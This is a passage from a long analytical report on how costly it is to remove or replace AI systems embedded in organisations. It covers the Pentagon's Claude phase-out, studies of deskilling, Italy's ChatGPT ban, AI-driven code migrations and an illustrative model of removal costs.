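The government had taken similar action against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, during Trump's first term. Many small American telephone companies had bought equipment from Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE because it was cheap. Officials feared that China could use the equipment to spy on or disrupt American networks. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020, set up a programme, known in the industry as "rip and replace", to pay small carriers to remove the equipment and replace it.

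That September, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, used carriers' reports to estimate that the work would cost about $1.8 billion. Congress appropriated $1.9 billion in December, but when the carriers applied for the money in early 2022, they asked for about $5.6 billion. The FCC approved $4.98 billion of those costs, which left it $3.08 billion short. It could promise the carriers it funded only about 40 cents for each dollar of approved costs.

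A carrier owed $10 million under the programme would therefore receive about $4 million and have to find the rest itself. Many rural carriers could not cover their shortfall, and some warned that they might have to withdraw from the programme or shut down parts of their networks, which in some areas had no competitor. The law gave each carrier one year from its first payment to finish, but let the FCC grant extensions of six months at a time. Carriers requested many extensions, citing shortages of money, equipment and tower crews, as well as bad weather.

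Congress did not close the funding gap until December 2024, when it allowed the FCC to borrow up to $3.08 billion and repay it by auctioning radio frequencies. By then the law was nearly five years old, and many carriers had not finished. Work continued through 2025 under further extensions.

The law was clear, and Nokia, Ericsson and others sell replacement equipment. But crews had to visit thousands of sites, often remote, and install the new equipment while the old network kept carrying calls. The carriers were also small and had to wait for public money. The Pentagon, by contrast, had a large budget of its own, and once engineers had made a new model work on a classified network, they could offer it to many users without visiting each one.

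### What the government could and could not force

The forecasts in these two cases erred in opposite directions. People around the Pentagon overestimated how long changing models would take, while the FCC's first cost estimate for the telephone networks was little more than a third of the costs it later approved. Users may overstate the difficulty of changes they dislike, and governments may underestimate the cost of changes they want, but two cases are too few to establish either tendency.

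The Claude case shows that a determined government can force the replacement of an embedded AI sooner than its users predict if good substitutes exist. Three rivals already had Pentagon contracts before the dispute began, and their models were improving every few months. Claude also kept running while the Pentagon prepared its successors, as the IRS's old tax system did. Trump had threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out, and in March the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran. Switching it off the same day would have been much harder.

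Neither case was strictly a removal, because rural customers still had telephones and intelligence analysts still had AI. The Pentagon came closest when some staff went back to Excel, and they had presumably done such searches by hand only a year or two earlier.

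## What would it cost to go back to working without AI?

The Pentagon had a rival supplier to turn to when it gave up Claude, but an organisation that gives up AI altogether does not. The cost of removal therefore depends on how much work the organisation can do without AI and how far its workload has grown beyond that capacity.

Suppose an insurer once had 100 claims handlers who each settled ten claims a day, or 1,000 in all. After some years with AI, it settles 3,000 a day and employs 60 handlers. Without the AI, those 60 could settle 600 claims a day, or 20% of the new volume. If lack of practice had made them 20% slower, they could settle 480, or 16%. Most of the shortfall comes from the growth in claims and the smaller staff rather than from lost practice.

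This arithmetic understates the effect of fading skill, because handlers who are out of practice may also make worse decisions, and new recruits need someone to teach them. The most direct evidence of how much skill people lose comes from medicine.

### Colonoscopies without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. In a 2025 paper, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had brought such software into routine use. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

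Before they began using AI software, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795). Afterwards, when they worked without it, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The fall was still associated with AI after Budzyń and colleagues, who ran the study, adjusted for other factors.

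Every doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers had assumed that doctors with that much experience would be less affected, according to The Hospitalist. Detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. That may mean even very good doctors are vulnerable, though unusually high rates also tend to fall back towards the average by chance.

Because patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, a change in the kind of patient, the season or some longer trend could explain part of the fall. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

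A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

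| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients while examining others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may fade some time after people stop using AI. If so, an organisation that removed its AI would face a few bad months rather than a permanent loss of skill.

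The trial is too small to settle this. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software hadn't improved their results, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and by the last phase they were on average about two years into the trial, so what they had learned could hide a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 procedures or fewer in that phase.

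### Skills that never form

A doctor who has performed 2,000 colonoscopies might recover her skill if she lost it, but someone who trains with AI from the start may never acquire it.

Anthropic tested this in 2026 with 52 programmers, most of them junior. All of them used Python every week, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

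The AI group learned less, averaging 50% on the quiz compared with 67% for the other group. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who delegated the whole task to it averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix their errors averaged 24%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked better questions. The quiz also came within minutes of the task, and Anthropic leaves open whether it predicts long-term skill.

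*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less.

While the AI is running, employers may not notice which workers still have the skills to do without it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, and checked which of them reached two major competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao argues that AI harms skill when it replaces practice and may help when it adds to practice, yet programmers in both groups can produce the same work with AI. The competitions' qualifying rounds seem to admit those who used AI in addition to practice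 and exclude those who used it instead. An insurer that judged its claims handlers only by the work they did with AI could therefore badly overestimate how well they would cope without it.

None of these studies shows that AI is eroding skills across a whole economy. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), nobody can yet tell whether it is, because experiments have measured what people can do unaided only in small groups, and the usage records that cover enormous numbers of people don't show what any of them could do alone.

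### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban later that month. Because every Italian user lost access at once, economists used public GitHub records to compare how programmers' activity changed in Italy and in countries that kept ChatGPT.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The 50% refers only to the chance that a programmer would publish a finished version of some software on a given day, which was about 2.4% to begin with. The fall appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their output showed no significant drop.

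A later version replaced that result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied more than 36,000 users over the first four working days of the ban. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing reported problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. This may be because beginners had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise, which is more plausible for the ChatGPT of early 2023 than for the coding agents of 2026.

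Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over the whole episode, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Bonabi and colleagues treat the use of new languages as a measure of learning, so the second result conflicts with Anthropic's, although a programmer can publish code in a new language without understanding it well.

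The studies disagree about beginners, since Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners gained the most output from having ChatGPT. The longer study is the better guide to the effects of removing AI, because software takes weeks to design, write and test, and a four-day study may have measured little more than the initial disruption.

Even so, 6.4% is a poor estimate of the effect of removing AI today. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so Italian programmers had lost almost none of their ability to work without it. They could also use GitHub Copilot, Claude or Google's Bard. Some got round the ban with software that hid their location, though Bonabi and colleagues found little sign that this affected the results.

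### Outages and four days without AI

AI was far more widely used by 2025, and it failed often. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared it with automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Traders there run programs that, for example, buy a digital token in one market and sell it at a higher price in another. The blockchain records when each program is released as well as the trades it makes, so Wu could distinguish writing software from using it.

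On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of traders who released a new program fell to about two-thirds of the normal level. It was just as low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading as usual. They have to act faster than a language model can answer, so traders use AI to write them but not to run them. By contrast, a claims agent that needs a model for every decision would stop working immediately in an outage.

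Some workers also keep part of their gains when they lose access to AI. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned its methods.

Other people cope less well without AI. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to stop using language models for four working days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the others included a junior software developer and an English teacher. Participants postponed tasks, accepted lower standards in their reading and writing, and often misjudged how long work would take. Several found ordinary web searches surprisingly laborious. The developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and one student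 said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due.

The volunteers also noticed benefits from working without AI. Some asked colleagues for help and found it better than the AI's, and several understood their work more clearly because they had reasoned it through themselves. Oh et al. attribute the difficulties mainly to workflows built around instant help, and less to lost skill. With ten volunteers and no comparison group, the study can't show how common the difficulties or the benefits are.

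A short interruption can look less disruptive than permanent removal because people can wait for it to end. The traders caught up on the third day partly because the AI was back, and one diarist planned to start her postponed tasks as soon as the study finished. If the AI never returned, the backlog would keep growing.

Interruptions can also look worse than removal, because organisations don't restructure for a four-day outage. Over a year, an insurer could retrain staff, hire more people, simplify its policies or stop doing work that only AI had made worthwhile. One participant thought that a year without language models would get people talking to each other more. Outage studies therefore measure the initial disruption of removing AI, but not the backlog or the recovery.

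### The argument that lock-in has begun

Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), that AI lock-in is already happening. They use the term for excessive reliance that deskills people, weakens their ability to function independently and leaves whole systems vulnerable if AI becomes unavailable or compromised. Their meaning is closer to the loss of fallback capacity than to lock-in as economists use the word.

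Kim and colleagues use detailed scenarios to trace how dependence on AI could escalate from individuals to societies to nations, and they recommend preparing at each level before the dependence becomes irreversible. As people hand over more of their thinking, their skills decay. Institutions then come to depend on AI that their staff can't replace, so service disruptions or conflicts between countries could do far more damage, up to the failure of national infrastructure.

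The individual step has the most data, but the results are mixed. The Polish doctors got worse and the Norwegians did not, while the programming and puzzle experiments measured learning over very short periods. These studies suggest that skills can decay or fail to form, but they don't show that this is happening widely.

Evidence for the societal step is weaker. The drop in hiring of junior insurance adjusters is consistent with it, but job postings can't show what the remaining staff could do without AI. Wu's outages delayed new trading programs, a much milder consequence than a hospital being unable to treat its patients.

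At the national level, recent events support the first half of the scenario. Governments do cut off AI suddenly, as Italy did in 2023 and the United States did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. In both cases people could turn to other companies' models, so neither shows what would happen if a country lost all of them at once, perhaps because of a shared flaw. The infrastructure failures remain hypothetical, but a country could reasonably prepare for them anyway, since data would come only after a disaster.

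Few AI researchers are looking for such data. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to users' thinking or mental health and none on deskilling. The gap is striking, even though their search would have missed relevant work that used other words and medical journals do publish on the subject.

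### Calculators, relearning and older software

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models could weaken abilities such as writing and critical judgement, which people need for almost everything else, including checking the AI's answers. The usual reply is that people have always given up skills to machines and seldom missed them. Calculators, for example, made most people slower at mental arithmetic, and little harm followed. The paper gives three reasons why that loss may be harmless: calculators are highly reliable, arithmetic is a narrow skill, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. It argues that language models make more errors and could affect a wider range of skills.

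The first of those differences will shrink as models improve. But the comparison is also a poor guide to removing AI. People can safely forget long division because nobody is going to withdraw every calculator, whereas an insurer might one day have to switch off its AI and would then need the skills it had allowed to fade.

People can relearn skills they have stopped using. The Norwegian trial is consistent with a quick recovery, and an experienced claims handler who has spent three years supervising AI would probably be competent again long before a new recruit was. But people can only recover a skill they once learned. If the insurer's younger staff have only ever approved an AI's decisions, its older staff would have to teach them the work while trying to settle several times as many claims as they used to.

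Ordinary software could take some of that load. Before giving up its AI, the insurer could use it to write a program with fixed rules for simple claims, such as a cracked windscreen below a certain price, and keep using the program afterwards, as Wu's traders did during outages. If the rules handled half of the 3,000 daily claims, the 60 handlers could settle 40% of the rest by hand. The rules would not work for claims where two drivers gave conflicting accounts of a crash. Somebody would also have to repair the program when policies changed, and Anthropic's AI group had fallen furthest behind in finding errors in code.

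The insurer could also lower its standards for a time. It might pay small claims without investigating them and accept more fraud, much as one of the Korean diarists decided that her emails to her professor didn't need perfect English.

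## Is AI making old and new systems easier to replace?

Working without AI may be getting harder, but replacing one piece of software with another seems to be getting easier, largely because of AI. This seriously weakens the comparison with COBOL. Banks and agencies kept their old programs partly because replacing them took years of skilled labour. If AI can do that work for a small fraction of the price, old systems become much easier to replace, and so do the AI systems that organisations are installing now.

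### Anthropic's claim and IBM's share price

Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), a post from 23 February, argued that old systems had survived because understanding their code cost more than rewriting it. It said Claude Code could now do most of the reading, tracing how programs call one another, finding the files they share and describing what each step does with the data. Anthropic said teams could modernise COBOL "in quarters instead of years".

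IBM makes the mainframes on which much of the world's COBOL runs. Its shares fell 13.2% that day, the most since October 2000 (Reuters, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*, 2026). That left them down 27% for the month (Vlastelica, *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*, 2026), so they must have lost about 16% before the post appeared. Software shares in general were also falling, and Klotz notes that an S&P index of the sector lost about a quarter of its value in the first three months of 2026, as investors worried that companies would use AI to write programs they had previously bought. The fall in IBM's shares is therefore weak evidence that AI makes COBOL easier to replace, and finished migrations are a better test.

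### Finished migrations

The best-documented case is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that Anthropic uses inside Claude Code. Jarred Sumner, who co-founded Bun and now works at Anthropic, used AI agents to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to Anthropic, the agents produced a million lines of code in under two weeks, and the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before Sumner's team adopted it. Nineteen new faults appeared afterwards, and the team has fixed them all. The AI work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, not counting Sumner's time. Anthropic says a migration of that size used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years.

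Two other cases come from Anthropic's *Wiz migrates a 50,000-line codebase with Claude Code* and from *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, a post by Asa Kalavade, who leads a competing migration service at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| Project | Work | Time with AI | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | A million lines, Zig to Rust | Under two weeks | Up to four years |
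| Anthropic internal tool | Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript | A weekend | None given |
| Wiz, a security company | 50,000 lines, Python to Go | About 20 hours | 2 to 3 months |
| Fiserv, a payments company | Mainframe modernisation | 17 months | More than 29 months |

All these figures come from companies that sell AI tools, and the last column consists of guesses about projects that never took place. Even so, the gap between the rows is too large to ignore. The first three projects moved fairly recent software between modern languages. Fiserv's was the only mainframe project, and AI shortened it by about 40%, which is valuable but far less than a reduction from years to weeks.

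Other reports on old systems are less complete. Morgan Stanley has converted more than 17 million lines of COBOL and other old code with an in-house AI tool, according to CIO Dive. Itaú Unibanco, a large Latin American bank that has been migrating its systems since 2018, says AI agents cut the time for moving overnight batch jobs by up to 70%. But neither the bank nor its contractor will say how long the work took before, or how many jobs have moved, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *GFT und Itaú Unibanco* (2026). The networking equipment maker Cisco has given an engineer an unlimited AI budget to replace nearly all its legacy code within two years, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco's 98% Rewrite* (2026), but the results will not be known for some time.

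### Work that a computer can check

The Bun rewrite went quickly because its agents had what Anthropic calls a built-in referee. The old program showed what the new one should do, so thousands of small comparisons could run without a person judging each one. Each failed test became an agent's next task. Many agents could also work at once, because most of Bun's 1,448 files could be split among them.

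When no suitable tests exist, engineers can build them. For Anthropic's internal tool, Mike Krieger had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic tasks through the old and new versions and compared the results. He threw away the output of the first two complete migrations, improved the instructions each time and kept the third. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes using the same approach on 40,000 lines of Fortran that simulate an underground reservoir for an energy company. The simulator had no tests, so Mistral built a system to check that the old and new programs produced matching numbers.

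AI does much less well when it can't see the tests. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* benchmark (October 2026), models rewrote 30 programs from one modern language into another and ten COBOL programs in Java, then were scored on hidden tests. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 69.8% of the tests, and the published averages imply that it did about equally well on COBOL. In Vals AI's breakdown of the modern programs, only Claude Fable 5 reproduced any of them fully, in 6 of 120 attempts. Running Sonnet 5.5 cost about $46 per program. A real project can spend far more, so these scores probably understate what a careful team could achieve.

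Agents also often fail to detect their own mistakes. Factory's *Legacy-Bench*, which tested models from early 2026 on old languages, found that in 97% of failures the agent had wrongly concluded that it succeeded. COBOL can be especially difficult because models have less of it to learn from than Python or JavaScript, as OpenAI notes in *Advancing coding in low-resource programming languages*.

Agents can look for the tests that a migration lacks. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Lingamneni (2026) ran three COBOL programs beside their Java replacements while agents searched for inputs that would reach untested parts of the code. Every accepted test gave the same result in both versions. In the most realistic program, the tests covered 91.9% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision, leaving about one in twelve unchecked.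 The largest program had only 4,114 lines, compared with about a million in the student aid system.

### Deciding, certifying and switching over

AI speeds up the early steps of replacing old systems. A Croatian public IT provider documented old mainframe jobs ten times faster, according to IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026). Kalavade reports that Itaú cut the time it spent understanding and testing its applications by more than 90%, and that BMW cut testing time by 75%.

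But comparing the new program with the old one can show only that they behave the same way. Someone still has to decide whether the old behaviour was right, as IRS staff did when they found faults in the Individual Master File. Anthropic leaves such decisions to people, who also decide the order of the work and whether the tests are good enough. Kalavade similarly says in ITPro's *'You need those experts to even define what these transformations are'* that COBOL experts must define what a migration should do.

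Some of a system's behaviour depends on things outside its code. The same COBOL program can round numbers differently depending on the compiler, which turns it into machine instructions, and on the computer that runs it. If a new system calculated interest one cent differently on each of ten million accounts, the bank's books would be out by $100,000 after one night. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization* reports that IBM made this argument in its reply to Anthropic, saying that moving code cannot reproduce decades of integration between hardware and software. IBM has an interest in keeping customers on its mainframes, but AWS, which would like them to leave, describes the same difficulty.

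Banks and insurers must also satisfy regulators, who will ask for proof that the migration missed nothing. Kalavade says that proof requires a record linking every part of the new system to the old one, and that an AI's description of the code is not enough. Google Cloud advises companies to test new code on production traffic before they switch to it. Kalavade has seen teams convert all their code and then stall because nobody had planned how to collect suitable test data.

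These later steps limit how much time AI can save overall. Testing typically takes more than half of a mainframe project's time, according to AWS. If testing and approval took 16 months of a 30-month project, an AI that did everything else ten times faster would shorten the project to a little over 17 months, about as long as Fiserv's took. AI can shorten some of the testing too, but a parallel run has to last as long as the events it covers. For example, a tax agency that wants to see its new system handle a filing season has to wait for that season.

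Cheaper labour also makes an old system cheaper to keep. Brian Klingbeil of Ensono, an IT services company, told clients in a blog post quoted by CIO Dive that AI makes it easier to stay on the mainframe. Suppose a bank spends $20 million a year on its old system and would spend $8 million on a new one. A migration that costs $150 million would pay for itself in twelve and a half years. If AI cuts the cost of migration to $60 million but also halves the annual cost of both systems, the yearly saving falls to $6 million and the migration still takes ten years to pay for itself.

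### Lock-in that was only labour

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI will push the cost of doing any measurable task towards the price of the computing it uses, but that checking the result will remain expensive because it takes human time and experience.

Catalini and colleagues apply this to switching costs. Customers often stay with a bank or payroll provider because it is a nuisance to move their records, redirect regular payments and set everything up again. Each of these tasks either succeeds or fails, so AI agents can do it and confirm the result. Agents could even run the old and new systems side by side until the new one was stable. Catalini and colleagues conclude that lock-in will disappear wherever it consisted only of this labour.

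They expect lock-in to survive if the supplier holds information that a customer can't export, such as a long history of interactions that has improved its service. It also survives if leaving requires other people to move too, because an agent can't make a customer's trading partners change systems. Legal responsibility is another obstacle, because moving a payroll company's data to a newcomer doesn't transfer its years of accepted tax filings or its obligation to pay for its mistakes.

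The theory expresses the cost of checking a task as

C = w(S) × t / S

where S is the checker's expertise, w(S) is the wage that such expertise commands, and t is how long it takes to learn whether the result was right. A supplier with a large record of past errors and disputes can divide this cost by a factor that grows with the record. If an insurer's current AI supplier can check a claims decision for half of what a rival would spend, the rival starts at a disadvantage even if moving the claims data costs nothing.

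Catalini and colleagues offer a model rather than measurements, but the mainframe projects fit it fairly well, since the work of writing code has shrunk faster than the work of proving that the code is correct. The weakest part of their argument is the assumption that agents will be able to carry out the switch. They expect online platforms to block customers' agents with technical limits and terms of service, and courts or lawmakers would then have to decide whether an agent counts as the customer. Klotz adds that software suppliers can also use AI to personalise their products and tie them more closely to a customer's work, which would create new switching costs as the old ones fall.

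The theory suggests that an insurer replacing its AI claims agents will soon be able to rewrite interfaces and prompts at little cost. Switching would still be difficult because the insurer would need regulatory approval, staff to supervise the new model, and information recorded only in the old model's notes.

### How freely users change models

OpenRouter gives programmers access to many companies' models through one interface. Switching models can take as little as changing one name in the code, though programmers should still test their prompts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) cites a study of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025. Closed models, which only their owners can distribute, handled about 80% of all tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Open models, which anyone can download and run,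 reached about 90% of the closed models' performance and cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models.

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, thinks users were paying for reliability and integration, and to avoid migrating. But migration was unusually easy on this service, so avoiding it probably explains only part of the premium. A model that is 10% worse on average may also fail at the difficult work a customer needs.

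Users appear less attached to the leading suppliers in Taboga's more recent estimates. These cover the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, a narrower group than in the earlier study, so the two sets of shares are not directly comparable.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Four US laboratories (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
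| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four laboratories' share fell sharply in six months, but their traffic nearly tripled. Much of the change must therefore come from growth in the use of other models, and the totals don't reveal how many existing applications switched. In Arthur's model, too, new adopters can choose a rival technology while earlier adopters keep the old one. But some existing users do switch, such as Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek's models to save several million dollars.

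AI suppliers also force their customers to practise replacing models. They retire old models at a few months' notice, so customers can't leave a rented model untouched for decades, the way the IRS could with much of the Individual Master File. Protests over GPT-4o's retirement only postponed it. If a supplier retires each model after two years, an insurer that starts in 2026 will have replaced its model four times by 2035. It will probably have up-to-date tests and staff who remember the last change.

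But few of the replacements that Kim found on GitHub went to a different provider, so most customers are practising only the move to the same company's next model. A company that downloads an open model may get no practice at all, because it can avoid retirements and run the same model for as long as its hardware lasts. That protects it from its supplier's decisions, but in 2045 it could have an old model and no staff who have ever replaced one.

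### Code that nobody has read

Easier migration may also produce the next generation of legacy systems. Anthropic advises engineers to review the results of the migration process instead of the code, and a single developer could hardly read a million new lines in two weeks. If nobody learns how the new program works, its owner may find it as hard to maintain and replace as COBOL systems are now, and much sooner after it was written.

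Edward Anderson, a professor at the University of Texas, and two colleagues interviewed dozens of programmers about AI and old software. He concludes in Texas McCombs' *AI Is Quick but Risky for Updating Old Software* that AI tends to create more technical debt per line than experienced engineers do, partly because it learns from existing code, including its defects. Interviews can't establish how large the difference is, and models are improving. The new version of Bun is better than the old one in several measurable ways, including memory use, which fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609 in one test of 2,000 repeated builds.

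Many COBOL programs perform well but are still hard to replace, and the same could be true of AI-written code that no one has read. However, an AI that can explain COBOL from 1975 can also explain code that another AI wrote last year, so a company might not need anyone who understands the program as long as it can ask a model. That makes unread code much less of an obstacle to replacement, but it also makes the company depend on AI to understand its own software.

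### Using AI to leave AI

An organisation can't end its dependence on AI through a migration that itself needs AI. A company that writes its own programs with AI still depends on an AI provider, though Klotz considers this a weaker form of lock-in than dependence on a software supplier, because several providers offer comparable models and the company keeps its code. The company can also run an open model on its own computers, though it usually loses some quality. These options help a company change AI suppliers, but not stop using AI.

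An organisation can use its AI to prepare for the AI's removal. Besides a program for simple claims, the insurer could have its claims agents write a manual of the rules they follow, which people would then have to check. It would need to do this before an emergency, because the agents could not write the manual once they had been switched off.

AI could also become harder to remove as it makes programming easier, because companies would have more software to maintain. Suppose a company's engineers can maintain two million lines of code by hand and ten million with AI. The company might find it easy to move all ten million lines to a new language or supplier, but without AI it would have nobody to maintain eight million of them.

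## How quickly can removal become prohibitively costly?

Removal can become prohibitively costly within two or three years if an organisation takes on more work while its staff leave. In the imaginary office described below, the cost of removal rises about fourteenfold between the first and third years of AI use. Surveys from 2026 suggest that very few employers are losing staff that fast, so the office is an extreme case, not a forecast.

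### An illustrative model

Suppose an office switches off its AI all at once. It pays engineers to disconnect the system, and some of its work goes undone until it has trained enough people. The cost of removal is

C = E + v × B

where E is the engineering cost, B is the backlog in staff-years (the work one person does in a year), and v is the loss from each staff-year of undone work. Removal pays if

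p × H > C

where p is the probability that the AI will cause serious harm if it stays, and H is the size of that harm.

The office starts with 1,000 staff-years of work a year and 1,000 people. Once it adopts AI, its work grows by 20% a year, while its staff falls to 900 after one year, 600 after two and 200 after three. If it removed the AI after one year, it would have 900 people to do the work of 1,200. If it could train 400 people a year and its workload stayed level from then on, it would close the gap of 300 in nine months. The gap would shrink steadily, so the office would be 150 people short on average and would build up a backlog of 150 × 0.75, or about 113 staff-years.

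In general, an office that is short of G people and trains R people a year needs G/R years to close the gap. Its average shortfall is G/2, so

B = G² / 2R

The table assumes that the engineering costs $20 million, each staff-year of work left undone costs the office $200,000, and the possible harm is $10 billion. The last column gives the probability of harm at which removal breaks even.

| Years of AI use | Work | Staff | Gap | Years to close it | Backlog | Removal cost | Break-even probability |
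|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 900 | 300 | 0.75 | 113 | $43m | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1,440 | 600 | 840 | 2.1 | 882 | $196m | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1,728 | 200 | 1,528 | 3.8 | 2,918 | $604m | 6.0% |

The backlog grows with the square of the gap because a larger gap leaves more work undone each day and takes longer to close. Between the first and third years, the gap grows fivefold and the backlog almost 26-fold. If the office believed its AI had a 1% chance of causing the harm, removal would be worthwhile after one year but not after two.

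These costs leave out the wages of the new staff. After three years of AI use, the office would permanently need 1,528 more people. At $80,000 each, they would cost about $122 million a year, minus what the office would no longer spend on AI. But the average loss per staff-year might be well below $200,000, because a sensible manager would leave the least important work undone first.

### Staff, workload and training speed

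The next table changes one assumption at a time for the office that removes its AI after three years.

| Assumption | Gap | Years to close it | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,528 | 3.8 | 2,918 |
| Keeps 600 staff | 1,128 | 2.8 | 1,590 |
| Keeps all 1,000 staff | 728 | 1.8 | 662 |
| Keeps 200 staff, but work never grows | 800 | 2.0 | 800 |
| Trains 800 people a year | 1,528 | 1.9 | 1,459 |
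| Trains 200 people a year | 1,528 | 7.6 | 5,837 |

Removal becomes harder even if every employee stays, because the work grows beyond what they can handle. Growth in the work alone produces a backlog of 662 staff-years and staff losses alone produce one of 800, but together they produce 2,918, about twice the sum of the separate backlogs.

It is too generous to assume that the office can always train 400 people a year, since after three years it has only 200 experienced people to teach them. If each recruit needs the attention of two trained colleagues, the workforce can grow by at most half each year. Under that limit, the backlog after one year of AI use is still about 112 staff-years. After three years it is about 5,400, and closing the gap takes more than five years.

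Work might also keep growing after the AI has gone. If it grew by 20% a year and the office trained 400 people a year, an office that had used AI for one year would catch up in about two years and five months. An office that had used it for two years would never catch up, because new work would eventually arrive faster than new staff. (In practice its customers would probably leave first.)

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) presents a more formal model in which the speed of retraining also matters. Each simulated person works either alone or with AI and tends to copy peers who do better. Skill grows with practice and fades with AI use. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts adopts AI only once AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. After everybody's skill has faded, the population returns to unaided work only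 if the value of AI-assisted work drops below 0.32. Those who give up AI do poorly at first, so few others copy them, and many go back to AI before they have relearned the work. Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold to 0.49, while the speed at which skills fade does not affect it.

A temporary increase in the value of AI-assisted work can be enough to keep this simulated population using AI after the value falls. When Lambiotte raised the value from 0.6 to 1.2 and later lowered it again, people kept using AI if the higher value had lasted about 16 time steps. That would be 16 weeks if people reconsidered their use of AI weekly. But the same assumption means that skills adapt over about five weeks, far faster than anyone learns to judge a disputed insurance claim, so the finding that a temporary increase can have a lasting effect is more useful than the estimate of how long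 it takes.

Park, Kim and Han (2026) reach a bleaker conclusion in *The enrichment paradox* because they assume that people learn slowly when they have little skill to build on. In their model, a population whose skill has fallen almost to zero hardly recovers even after the AI is gone. Lambiotte assumes instead that beginners improve fastest. Employers train complete beginners all the time, so the pessimistic assumption fits best where nobody is left to teach them.

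### The value of waiting

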